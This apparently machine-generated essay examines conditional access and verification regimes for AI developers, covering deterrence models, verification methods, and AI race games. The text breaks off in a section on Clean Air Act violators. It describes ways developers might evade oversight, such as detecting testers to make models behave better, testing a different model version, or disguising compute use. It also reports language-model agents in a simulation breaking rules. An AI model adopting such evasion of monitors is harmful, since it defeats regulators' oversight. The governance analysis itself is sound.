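# Conditional Access to AI Markets and Safety Regimes When Compliance Cannot Be Verified

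## What conditional access is and what can be seen of a developer's conduct

Under conditional access, a gatekeeper admits an entrant to a market or regime, or supplies it with an input, only while the entrant meets stated conditions. Environmental agencies, public buyers and financial authorities have used conditional access for decades, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence. There, the entrant is a developer, meaning a company that trains advanced AI models. The gatekeeper, which can grant, suspend and restore access, may be a state, a regulator, another company or a group of developers. Much of the conduct that a gatekeeper would like to set conditions on takes place inside the developer's offices and data centres, where the gatekeeper sees little.

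Suppose a regulator lets a developer sell its models on condition that the developer tests every new model for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff. After a year, the developer files a summary stating that it ran all the tests. One of its engineers then tells the regulator that the research teams spent three months working with a newer model that nobody had tested. The company replies that this model was an experiment and not yet in use, so the duty to test did not yet apply. The regulator has to decide whether the developer may keep selling its models, without a copy of the newer model, any logs or an inspector in the building.

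### Kinds of access and kinds of condition

In that example the gatekeeper controls a product market. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of September 2025 that Kwon and Casper (2026) analyse in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, would work in the same way. Developers that did not comply with a federal evaluation programme could not release an advanced system to outsiders. A gatekeeper can instead control an input, such as chips or rented computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which developers announce large training runs in advance, and companies that rent out computing power check for the announcement before supplying them. Access can also mean membership of a safety regime, which may bring shared research, use of other members' systems, or just some assurance that other members are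 holding back too.

A developer that loses a market can still train models and use them in house. If it loses its supply of chips, it can keep running the ones it has, but its future training suffers whether or not it meant to sell the result. If it is expelled from a safety regime, it loses the shared benefits, and its rivals may stop restraining themselves. A developer's access value is how much more continued access is worth to it than its best alternative, and this is the most that exclusion can take from it.

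Exclusion, the loss of access, may last for a fixed time, until the developer reforms, or permanently. Fixed bans and fines are backward-looking sanctions, which are penalties the gatekeeper imposes for a past violation regardless of what the developer does next. A forward-looking condition is a requirement the developer must meet from now on to keep or regain access. The regulator in the example could fine the company for the three untested months, or it could let sales continue only if the company logs all internal use of new models and opens the logs to inspection.

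The fine and the logging condition require different evidence. To justify the fine, the regulator must establish what happened in a period for which it has no records. To apply the logging condition, it must check whether logs exist now and are complete. That is still hard, but it does not require deciding whether the engineer was right. A safe harbour, which gives legal protection or lighter scrutiny to those who meet a stated standard, also requires evidence of compliance. If nobody can tell who meets the standard, anyone can get the protection by claiming to meet it.

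### Three senses of "cannot be verified"

Monitoring is any gathering of evidence about conduct, even if the evidence is inconclusive. Verification is monitoring good enough to establish, to an agreed level of confidence, whether a developer kept a rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, gives 90 per cent confidence as an example of what a verifier might accept.

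Sometimes a gatekeeper cannot verify a developer's conduct because it does not observe the conduct at all. It receives no complaints, and no records leave the company, so it cannot tell a violation from compliance.

More often the gatekeeper observes the conduct with error. It receives a signal, which is evidence that is more likely after a violation than after compliance but proves neither. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers break the testing rule in a given year. Staff complain about 60 of those 100 and, through a misunderstanding or a grudge, about 45 of the 900 that complied. If every complaint leads to exclusion, the detection probability (the chance that a violation in a given period produces a signal that triggers a penalty) is 60 per cent, but 45 of the 105 excluded developers had complied. Each of those 45 cases is a false alarm, a signal that triggers a penalty against a compliant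 developer. A gatekeeper that demands stronger evidence will punish fewer innocent developers but miss more guilty ones, unless it can get better evidence.

A gatekeeper may also know about conduct that it cannot prove to others. Contract economists call such facts observable but not verifiable. An intelligence service may have learned of a violation from a source it cannot reveal, and Baker and colleagues list third parties' difficulty in checking such findings as one weakness of intelligence as a method. A regulator may hold confidential files that it cannot show to a foreign partner. Even when the gatekeeper is quite sure of its finding, a court will not accept it, fellow members of a regime have to take it on trust, and other developers cannot tell whether an exclusion is deserved or arbitrary.

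The remedy for unobserved conduct is access to the company. For error-prone evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome steps: asking for clarification, investigating, demanding more intrusive checks on a narrow point, ordering a temporary pause of the computers concerned, and imposing a partial penalty. More investigation may not help a gatekeeper that already knows the truth but cannot show it.

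### What outsiders can see in 2026

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws signed in late 2025, require large developers to post their safety frameworks online, review them every year and publish material changes within 30 days. Anyone can read what a company promised and notice where it promised very little. Publication does not show whether the company follows its framework. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts compliance with declared testing protocols among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon, but they would need access to do so, and Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either state law.

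The behaviour of a released model is the easiest conduct to check. Users report faults, and researchers, journalists and competitors look for weaknesses, all without the developer's permission. Baker and colleagues note some limits to these checks. Tests of a public product do not cover systems that the company keeps to itself. A dishonest developer might recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and make the model behave better for them, though they think recognising testers may be difficult. Nor does a model's output show why it misbehaved. A model that helps with an attack may have had weak safeguards from the start, or someone may have trained the safeguards away.

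It is much easier to see how much computing power a developer has than what it is used for. Advanced chips are physical, specialised and made by few firms; the UN board puts the share of one manufacturer, TSMC, at about 90 per cent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), calculates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, a load that leaves traces in power supply and construction. But a power bill does not show what the chips computed. Outside measurements can sometimes distinguish training a model from inference, which is running a finished one, but Scher and Thiergart think many such methods are easy to fool, for instance by a developer willing to train 20 per cent more slowly. The developer may also rent computing power in another country.

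When a company reports the results of its own safety tests, outsiders mostly have to trust it. Scher and Thiergart write that self-reported results provide "very little confidence" on their own. Under both state laws, the regulator receives summaries of risk assessments but not the test data or methods behind them. A company could test a different version from the one it deploys, and Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release without any intent to deceive. It could also test half-heartedly, since a weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability gives the same result as a thorough test of a model that lacks it. Outside auditors, or evaluators who work inside the company, can reduce the need for trust, but they too depend on a science of testing that is still immature, so even an honest report may be wrong.

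Outsiders learn about the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, mainly when it fails. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires its signatories to report serious breaches, including those involving unreleased models. Breaches are a poor guide to how careful a company is, because a very capable thief may succeed against a careful company, while a careless one may never be targeted or may not notice a theft. Inspectors can judge fairly easily whether a building is secure against the removal of chips, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to be harder to confirm the much higher level of security that weights need. Staff are a useful source of information about weight security because, as Baker and colleagues note, many security rules plainly affect most employees' daily work.

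A company's internal use of unreleased models is the least visible conduct, because there are no customers to complain and no product for researchers to examine. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do, or what the company uses them for. Regulators learn about these systems only from the company, from an incident it must report, or from an employee who decides to speak.

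### What verification methods could add

Several research groups have studied how much of this hidden conduct an outsider could detect, mostly in the context of treaties between states, where an opponent is prepared to spend billions of dollars on deception. Baker and colleagues say the verifier must check both that a developer's declared uses of computing power are accurate and within the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. A developer that wants to cheat will pick the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only twice in ten, the detection probability of the whole regime is close to two in ten. This leaves aside the higher cost of some routes and the chance that a developer spreads small violations over several of them. Strict checking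 of declared models therefore adds little while undeclared ones go unexamined.

Scher and Thiergart give the most specific estimates of readiness, measured as the time needed to design each method and put it in place.

| Method | What it depends on | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, their owners and locations | Legal duty to report | Under 1 year |
| Count of chips in a data centre | Inspectors on site, identifiers on chips | Under 1 year |
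| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Safe channels and protection for staff | Under 1 year |
| Watch on what enters and leaves a data centre | Jointly monitored gates and cameras | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for power use and data traffic | Mass production and installation | 1–3 years |
| Proof that the tested model is the deployed one | Secure chips that sign a record of what they ran | 1–4 years |
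| Secure processor and tamper-proof case beside each chip | New hardware that all sides trust | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and call their assumptions very optimistic. The estimates are measured from the start of such an effort, so the two years since the report appeared do not by themselves bring any method closer.

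The methods closest to being ready for use rely on people. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. A violation on that scale would have many potential witnesses, but it is unclear how many would speak up. A company can limit knowledge of a violation to a small, loyal group, and the number of people it needs may fall as AI systems do more of the engineering. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues regard such methods as quick to set up but less suitable as an agreement's only means of verification.

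Besides counting chips, inspectors on site can watch a safety test as the company runs it or review code, at some risk to trade secrets. They can also confirm a physical limit on what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing a data centre into small groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text from a finished model but not the constant updates that a large training run requires. Inspectors and cameras could check the wiring without reading the company's code. The limit might hinder legitimate work with images or video, and it could become less effective if training methods change.

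The tools a verifier needs to establish what a data centre computed are not ready. In one method, partial re-running, the developer declares what it ran, and the verifier repeats randomly chosen segments on computers that both sides trust and compares the results. Harack and colleagues would combine this check with a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, so that tests can run on secret material without either side seeing it. They judge that rules about computation in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Devices attached outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to build and install, while new features inside the chips would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

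Some modern chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that it would withstand a determined attacker. They cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related security technologies from Intel and AMD, and estimate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips would cost about $120 billion. The UN board consulted experts whose views on hardware methods ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

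The four studies broadly agree that methods relying on people are closest to ready and methods relying on chips are furthest away, but their findings are not independent. Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, one author worked on both the Oxford and the RAND papers, and Baker, Harack, Trager and Scher all took part in the round table behind the UN brief. The studies' pessimism about technology also applies only partly to a regulator dealing with a company in the regulator's own territory. A company is a weaker opponent than a hostile state, and the law is a more immediate obstacle than technology for such a regulator, though a legislature can give it the right to enter premises, copy records and question staff.

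### Why rules at market entry miss internal use

Product regulation commonly assumes that a company builds a product and then sells it, that harm comes from customers' use, and that regulators should therefore check the product at the point of sale. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before they test. The AI rules that Kwon and Casper compared, as those rules stood in January 2026, mostly follow the older approach of checking at the point of sale. But a developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or without ever selling it. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards, and may have permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. They can also help build the next model, so by the time a product reaches the market, decisions that nobody outside could examine have already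 shaped it.

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but it defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use. A model that runs experiments for its maker fits both the exemption and this definition, and the company has good reason to claim the exemption. The code of practice partly closes this gap by asking signatories to assess risks over a model's whole life. But the detailed reports on a model's abilities are due when the company places it on the market. For a model used only within the company, the regulator mainly receives a high-level description of the company's procedures.

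The US federal bill most clearly shows the weakness of using market access to influence developers. It would require every covered developer to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. If a developer refuses, the penalty that applies to the model itself is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as release outside the developer's custody. Such a ban would not constrain a company that had no plan to release the model.

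The California and New York laws do address internal use. Developers must describe how they handle its risks and send the regulator confidential summaries every quarter. They must also review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". Both laws also let the developer decide how much a model must change before a new disclosure is due. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March the system may be considerably more capable, although no single adjustment was large enough to require a new disclosure.

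These drafting problems have a circular problem beneath them. To use its power to demand documents, a regulator has to know whom to ask and what to ask for, which is the information it lacks about internal models. New York's law helps it know whom to ask, since large developers must register and renew every two years, but the register does not list their internal systems. Regulators therefore depend heavily on insiders like the engineer in the opening example. California law would protect her if her job included assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but the New York act has no equivalent provision.

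## When the threat of losing access changes behaviour

A regulator that relies on insiders and incident reports will miss some violations and accuse some compliant developers. It can still change developers' behaviour if they have enough to lose and the evidence is more likely to implicate those that break the rules than those that comply.

The usual starting point for working out how strong a threat must be to deter is Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. A one-in-ten chance of losing 100 then deters as well as a certain loss of 10, at least for people who care only about the average outcome. Because catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs little, the argument seems to favour rare detection and very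 heavy penalties. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects the number of offences more than its severity does, and adds that no prominent theory explained why.

Unlike a fine, exclusion can't penalise a developer by more than its access is worth. A heavier penalty also does more harm to developers that the gatekeeper excludes by mistake.

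### The two conditions

Suppose a gatekeeper and a developer deal with each other every year. Access is worth *v* a year more to the developer than its best alternative, and compliance costs it *c* a year. A violation saves *c* and may also bring a one-off gain, *g*, such as a lead over a rival. The gatekeeper excludes the developer with probability *q* if the developer violated the rule that year (the detection probability) and with probability *f* if it complied (the false-alarm probability). Exclusion starts the following year and lasts *T* years, after which the developer returns with a clean record. The discount factor *d* is what one unit of money next year is worth today. It is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts the arrangement will last.

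Let *V* be the present value of membership to a developer that always complies. It earns *v* − *c* this year. Next year it is probably still a member, and its membership is again worth *V*. With probability *f* it has to wait *T* years first, which reduces that value to d^T × V. So:

V = (v − c) + d × [(1 − f) × V + f × d^T × V]

Solving for *V* gives:

**V = (v − c) / (1 − d + d f (1 − d^T))**

The term 1 − d^T is the share of a membership's value that a member loses when excluded for T years. With *d* at 0.9, a one-year exclusion removes 10 per cent of that value and a permanent exclusion removes all of it.

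Now suppose the developer considers violating the rule for one year. It gains *c* + *g* at once, and its chance of exclusion rises from *f* to *q*. Exclusion would cost it (1 − d^T) × V, starting a year from now. Compliance therefore pays if:

**d (q − f)(1 − d^T) V ≥ c + g**

This is the incentive condition. Checking a single year is enough, because if one violation is never worthwhile, a series of them isn't either.

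The joining condition is that *V* must exceed the costs of joining, which a developer does not get back if it loses access. A new member may have to install logging, tighten security, show inspectors its trade secrets or give up business elsewhere. Without these costs, any developer with *v* above *c* would join, since at worst it would return to its best alternative.

### A worked example

Suppose access is worth 10 a year, compliance costs 2, and a violation brings no extra gain. Suppose also that *d* is 0.9, the detection probability is 30 per cent and the false-alarm probability is 5 per cent. A violation saves the developer 2, so to deter it, the threat must cost the developer at least 2 on average.

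| Length of exclusion | Value of honest membership | Expected loss from one violation | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76.6 | 1.72 | No |
| 2 years | 73.7 | 3.15 | Yes |
| 5 years | 67.6 | 6.22 | Yes |
| 10 years | 61.9 | 9.07 | Yes |
| Permanent | 55.2 | 12.41 | Yes |

A one-year exclusion is too short to deter the violation. The developer would lose about 7.7 if excluded and saves only 2 by violating, but the violation raises the chance of exclusion by only 25 percentage points, and the loss comes a year later. Adjusted for both, the expected loss is 1.72, which is less than the 2 saved. A two-year exclusion would be enough to deter the violation, as would one of about 14 months.

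Permanent exclusion deters about four times as strongly as a two-year ban, but it reduces the value of honest membership from about 74 to 55. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, a developer that always complies has a 40 per cent chance of being wrongly excluded at least once within ten years. It can return after a two-year ban, but permanent exclusion takes away all its later profits. If joining costs 60, an honest developer will join only under the two-year rule.

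The gatekeeper would then have a very strong threat but no developers left to use it on. Some margin above the minimum severity is sensible, because a gatekeeper will not know *c* and *g* exactly. Going beyond that margin mostly makes membership worse for developers that would comply anyway. Developers with good alternatives or thin profits will leave first. A developer that keeps thorough logs and encourages its staff to report problems may also leave early, if its openness produces more false alarms than a rival's secrecy does.

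If detection falls to 8 per cent, even permanent exclusion fails to deter violations. A violation then raises the chance of exclusion by only three percentage points, so the expected loss is 1.5, less than the saving of 2. Because the gatekeeper cannot lengthen the penalty any further, it needs either a detection probability of at least 9 per cent or fewer false alarms.

Loosening the standard of proof is a poor way to raise detection. If the gatekeeper acts on weaker evidence, and detection rises to 45 per cent and false alarms to 20 per cent, the gap between them is still 25 points. But under permanent exclusion, the value of honest membership drops to 29, and the expected loss from a violation falls from 12.4 to 6.4. A developer that expects to lose access soon, even if it complies, has less reason to protect that access.

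Better evidence helps in both ways. At the rates in the earlier staff complaints example (60 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms), a one-year exclusion is enough because the expected loss rises to 3.8.

A large one-off gain can also make the threat fail. With *g* at 15, a violation is worth 17, while the expected loss from permanent exclusion at 30 per cent detection is only 12.4. Detection would have to reach 39 per cent to deter it. Impatience has a similar effect. If *d* is 0.5, because the developer sees a 50 per cent chance that the whole arrangement will be gone in a year, the expected loss falls to 1.9, slightly too little to deter even the ordinary violation. A company that expects the important part of AI development to be over soon may similarly give little weight to a licence that pays off over decades.

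### Why access has to be profitable

Compliance costs affect both sides of the incentive condition, because they raise the gain from a violation and reduce the profit the developer would lose. In the example with permanent exclusion, doubling the compliance cost to 4 doubles what a violation saves and cuts the expected loss from 12.4 to 9.3. If compliance cost as much as access was worth, the developer would lose nothing by being excluded.

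*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies firms that promise high quality to customers who can judge a product only after buying it. It assumes that no court would enforce the promise, and that if a firm cheated one customer, all customers would know by the next period and permanently stop buying its high-quality goods. Even so, it finds that firms would always cheat at the ordinary competitive price, because that price only covers costs and a firm loses no profit when its customers leave. To prevent cheating, customers have to pay a premium, and the future profit from it must be worth more than the one-time gain from selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one.

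Klein and Leffler's customers are like a gatekeeper that detects every violation, makes no mistakes and excludes permanently. In the worked example, such a gatekeeper could threaten a loss of 72 instead of 12.4. Error-prone evidence therefore removes most of the threatened loss, and access has to be more valuable to compensate. Klein and Leffler similarly note in a footnote that the premium has to be higher if customers share information badly or forget.

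In 1984 Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz applied the same idea to employment. An employer that can only occasionally check on its staff pays them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if it fires them for shirking. The extra pay works like a bond that workers forfeit on dismissal, although they never had to put down any money.

A gatekeeper in AI can create such a bond by limiting how many developers get access, or by giving those with access benefits they cannot get elsewhere. Both approaches have drawbacks. Limits on entry protect established companies from competition, and a government that comes to depend on a few of them may find it hard to exclude any. A safety regime between states is more complicated because the value of membership also depends on how many other states join.

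### Penalties when nobody cheated

If the threat of exclusion makes every developer comply, any exclusion is a mistake. With 20 members, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per year, the gatekeeper would exclude an innocent developer about once a year.

Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this situation in 1984 using a cartel whose members agree to keep output low but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats or when demand is weak. To deter cheating, all of them raise output for a fixed time whenever the price drops below an agreed level. No firm has a reason to cheat under this rule, but price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. The members may understand that no one cheated, but if they stopped responding to low prices, cheating would become safe.

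The harm from these mistakes is a reason to investigate before excluding anyone. An investigation that clears half of the innocent developers and none of the guilty reduces *f* from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Under permanent exclusion, the value of honest membership would rise from 55 to 65, and the expected loss from a violation from 12.4 to 16.2. The gatekeeper could then choose a shorter exclusion. Real investigations will also clear some violators, so the gain depends on how many.

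Another option is to wait for a second alarm. If errors in different years are independent, a developer that violates the rule in two successive years has a 9 per cent chance of triggering two alarms, against 0.25 per cent for a developer that complies. Two alarms are therefore 36 times as likely after violations as after compliance, while a single alarm is only six times as likely. But most violators escape, including any that needed to break the rule only once.

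### How long a good reputation lasts

The incentive condition does not take past conduct into account. A gatekeeper that tracks a developer's record will treat that developer more favourably after ten good years, and the prospect of this may itself encourage compliance.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained how concern for reputation can change behaviour. Suppose a chain store threatens a price war against any competitor that opens nearby, though a price war would cost the store more than sharing the market. If everyone knows this, the store will not fight the last possible competitor, so it has no reputation to protect when it meets the one before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier competitor, so the threat deters none of them. But if competitors see even a small chance that the owner is someone who always fights, an ordinary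 owner has reason to fight early competitors so that later ones stay away. In the same way, an opportunistic developer may keep the rules to preserve the gatekeeper's belief that it might be careful on principle.

The threat of losing access works less well over time if outsiders cannot see conduct clearly. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that goes against its short-term interest when others receive only noisy signals. In their main model, a long-lived player is either committed to one way of acting or free to act in its own interest. A series of short-lived players see the signals and try to work out which kind they face. If the long-lived player is not committed, they almost certainly find out eventually.

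Suppose a principled developer triggers an alarm in 5 per cent of years, and an opportunist that breaks the rules triggers one in 30 per cent. If a gatekeeper thinks the two types are equally likely, one alarm lowers its estimate of the chance that the developer is principled to about 14 per cent. If it was already 99 per cent sure, one alarm lowers the estimate only to about 94 per cent. An opportunist with an excellent record can therefore break the rules occasionally and keep most of the gatekeeper's trust. As it continues to do so, alarms become more frequent than a principled developer would trigger, and the gatekeeper realises it is an opportunist. Under perfect monitoring, a reputation can last because the first violation would expose the opportunist.

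Cripps and colleagues also give conditions under which the result holds when the observer is long-lived, as a regulator is. Their theorem concerns the very long run, with no specified date, so reputation may encourage compliance for years, especially by a young company that outsiders are still unsure about. Once outsiders have worked out what kind of company it is, its compliance depends only on the incentive condition.

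Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of fresh uncertainty, as in models where a player's character can change by chance. New owners or a new chief executive might have this effect on a developer. It therefore seems sensible for a gatekeeper to reassess developers after such changes, and not to cut back checks just because a developer's record is clean. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between AI users and developers. It includes users who still make occasional, costly checks after they have come to trust a developer, and who become stricter again if a check reveals bad conduct. It does not model regulators as players who also adapt.

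### The temptation to forgive

The analysis so far assumes that the gatekeeper always carries out its threat. But exclusion cannot undo a violation, and it may harm the gatekeeper. A government that suspends a developer may lose tools its own agencies use, and a safety regime that expels a member loses whatever influence it had over that member. If the gatekeeper believes that its threat works, it also has reason to think that the accused developer is innocent. For these reasons, it will be tempted to accept an apology instead of excluding the developer.

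Developers can foresee this. If the gatekeeper carries out only half of the exclusions that its rules call for, the detection probability in the worked example is in effect 15 per cent. A violator then loses 1.64 on average from a two-year exclusion, which is no longer enough to deter violations. The gatekeeper would have to raise the exclusion to three years to make up for its leniency, and a longer exclusion is harder to carry out.

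A threat to withdraw access is easier to believe when the gatekeeper has its own reason to carry it out. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers leave because they expect another bad product, not to punish the seller. A regulator has a similar reason to withdraw access if a violation shows that a developer's models are unsafe now. It has less reason if the violation was a missed report about a model the developer has since retired.

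Forward-looking conditions help with credibility because the gatekeeper benefits from them, for example through better logs or a resident inspector, but they may do little to deter violations. In the worked example, compliance pays only if losing and regaining access costs a violator about 8.9 in total, more than four years of compliance costs. A developer that can return at once by promising to do what the rules already required has lost nothing by breaking them. A gatekeeper that relies on reform alone must therefore require more than the original rule did, or keep the developer out until the reform is complete.

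Like the chain store, a gatekeeper that supervises many developers may also exclude one to show the others that it is serious. But the argument about fading reputations also applies to gatekeepers. If outsiders cannot see the evidence, they cannot easily tell a justified decision to drop a case from a weak one, so each quiet act of leniency does little damage to the gatekeeper's reputation.

Enforcement also costs money and staff. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play users, developers and regulators over ten rounds. When regulation was expensive, GPT-4o agents playing users tended not to trust AI, those playing developers tended to break the rules, and those playing regulators tended to do their job only part of the time. Cooperation by developers and regulators started high and declined in every scenario. Language models acting out a game are weak evidence about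 real agencies, but real agencies also have an incentive to enforce less when enforcement is expensive.

### An experiment with random errors

The theory gives reasons for both firmness and leniency. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people balance the two when bad acts can be accidents. They had 384 volunteers at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round a player could cooperate, which cost the player something and gave the partner a larger benefit, or defect, which did neither. The game had a seven in eight chance of continuing after each round, so a pair played about eight rounds on average.

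In the main treatments, a computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players saw what their partner did but not what the partner had intended. The experimenters tested four ratios of benefit to cost. At the lowest, 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. At the three higher ratios, cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

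Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies players used in the last four games of each session and calculated what each strategy would earn against that mix.

| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which players cooperated | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Return to cooperation after punishing | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% |
| Points from always defecting | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
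| Points from never cooperating again after one defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Points from punishing once after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

Where cooperation was an equilibrium, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection between 63 and 67 per cent of the time. At the highest ratio, the rate was 66 per cent with the usual error rate, 77 per cent when the computer reversed one choice in 16, and 42 per cent when it made no errors. Many players said afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an accident. At the highest ratio, a player who waited for two defections and then punished once would have earned 24 per cent more than one who never forgave. At the lowest ratio, a lenient player would have earned less than half as much as one who always defected.

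The atlas of repeated studies kept by FORRT, an open replication group, records one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

For a gatekeeper, the experiment supports patience with a first signal of a violation when errors are common and the relationship is valuable to both sides, but it does not support announcing that the first violation will go unpunished. Fudenberg and colleagues found that strategies that defected at first and cooperated later would have earned slightly more than the best strategy anyone used, by 0.2 per cent at the highest ratio and 5.3 per cent at a ratio of 2. None of the players seem to have noticed this, but a company with lawyers and months to study the rules would be more likely to.

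One lenient strategy does withstand such exploitation at the highest ratio. A player using it keeps cooperating after a single bad round but stops for good after two in a row. Players could safely defect once if there were no errors, but when errors are possible, even one deliberate defection is dangerous because an accident in the next round would trigger permanent punishment.

The comparison with gatekeepers is loose in some ways. The players were equals and earned an average of $22 per session. They saw accurately what had happened and were unsure only about intent, whereas a regulator often does not know whether anything happened. Punishing a partner also saved the punisher the cost of cooperating, but a gatekeeper may lose money by excluding a developer, so the temptation to forgive is likely to be stronger outside the laboratory.

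### When one violation could decide a race

Skipping a safety test saves a developer some money and time, but secretly training a far more capable model might give it a lead worth more than all its future access. In that case, *g* is so large that the usual remedies of better evidence and longer exclusion may not be enough.

Researchers who model AI races often assume stakes of this kind. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round has a prize of 4 and the whole race has a prize of 100. A safe move costs 1 and advances a player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advances them by 1.5. The game lasts nine rounds on average, so the round prizes add up to about 36. A gatekeeper that could take away only the round prizes would have little influence over a player who thought one unsafe move would win the race.

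Reducing the gain from breaking an agreement can help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements between two rival powers by how much the first to defect would improve its chance of winning. It argues that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. On this view, monitoring that catches a secret project early is valuable even if no penalty follows, because the violator has had less time to get ahead.

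Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out a full game of this type. Two governments agree to pause the development of frontier AI, but each can advance in secret. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each side before the cost of monitoring, an undetected advance is worth 3.2 and a race is worth 1. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if detected in time, so it breaks even when the chance of detection is about 32 per cent.

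That figure is fairly low, but it only makes cheating unattractive. A government that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Gan also has both governments pay for monitoring in advance, and they refuse to join if it costs more than the 1.5 each gains from cooperation.

The monitoring the two sides need becomes more expensive as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a secret project started later catches up with the paused frontier sooner. At the start, the leader has 12 months to discover and respond to a secret advance by the follower, but after two years it has less than six. In the example, the two sides can support the pause until just before the end of month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, they can support it until nearly month 32, and if it costs twice as much, they never join.

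The governments in Gan's model are less tempted to forgive than the gatekeepers above, because restarting lets them recover some of what they would lose to the other side's advance. In the example, restarting gains a government 1.2 in strategic value and adds 0.8 in spending and risk. A regulator that suspends a company usually makes no such gain.

The model leaves out much of what makes conditional access difficult. Its players are governments, not companies, and it assumes that every finding of a violation is true. False alarms would make agreement harder, since some pauses would collapse even though both sides had complied. The model also covers only one round of decisions, after which a government that has started to advance cannot stop. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Even with these payoffs,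 a race in which both sides cheat remains a possible outcome.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes the assumption that a secret advance is attractive. It argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. The race is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other does too. Each would cheat mainly out of fear that the other was cheating. Verification can then be far from perfect, as long as it gives states enough confidence to calm that fear.

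Gan's example shows how dangerous advancing alone must be for this argument to hold. In it, the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both sides pause and 20 per cent if one advances alone. If the second figure were above 34 per cent and everything else stayed the same, an undetected advance would be worth less to the cheater than mutual restraint, so neither side would need the threat of a penalty to stop it from cheating a partner it trusted. A company may still think cheating is worthwhile at that level of risk, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

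## How pollution regulators and public buyers treat past violators

A polluter might put off a costly repair, and a government supplier might pay a bribe to win a contract. Officials have long dealt with both kinds of violation, but these firms are rarely in a race that one violation could decide. American air regulators usually let a violating plant stay open, but watch it more closely and fine it more heavily until it fixes its problems. Public buyers exclude dishonest suppliers altogether, though in principle only until they can trust them again.

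### High-priority violators under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act and its amendments require industrial plants to keep their pollution below set limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the framework, and state and regional agencies do much of the inspecting. Regulators classify a plant that breaks a rule as a "regular violator" until it resolves the problem. If the violation is serious or the plant has a bad record, they can classify it as a "high-priority violator".

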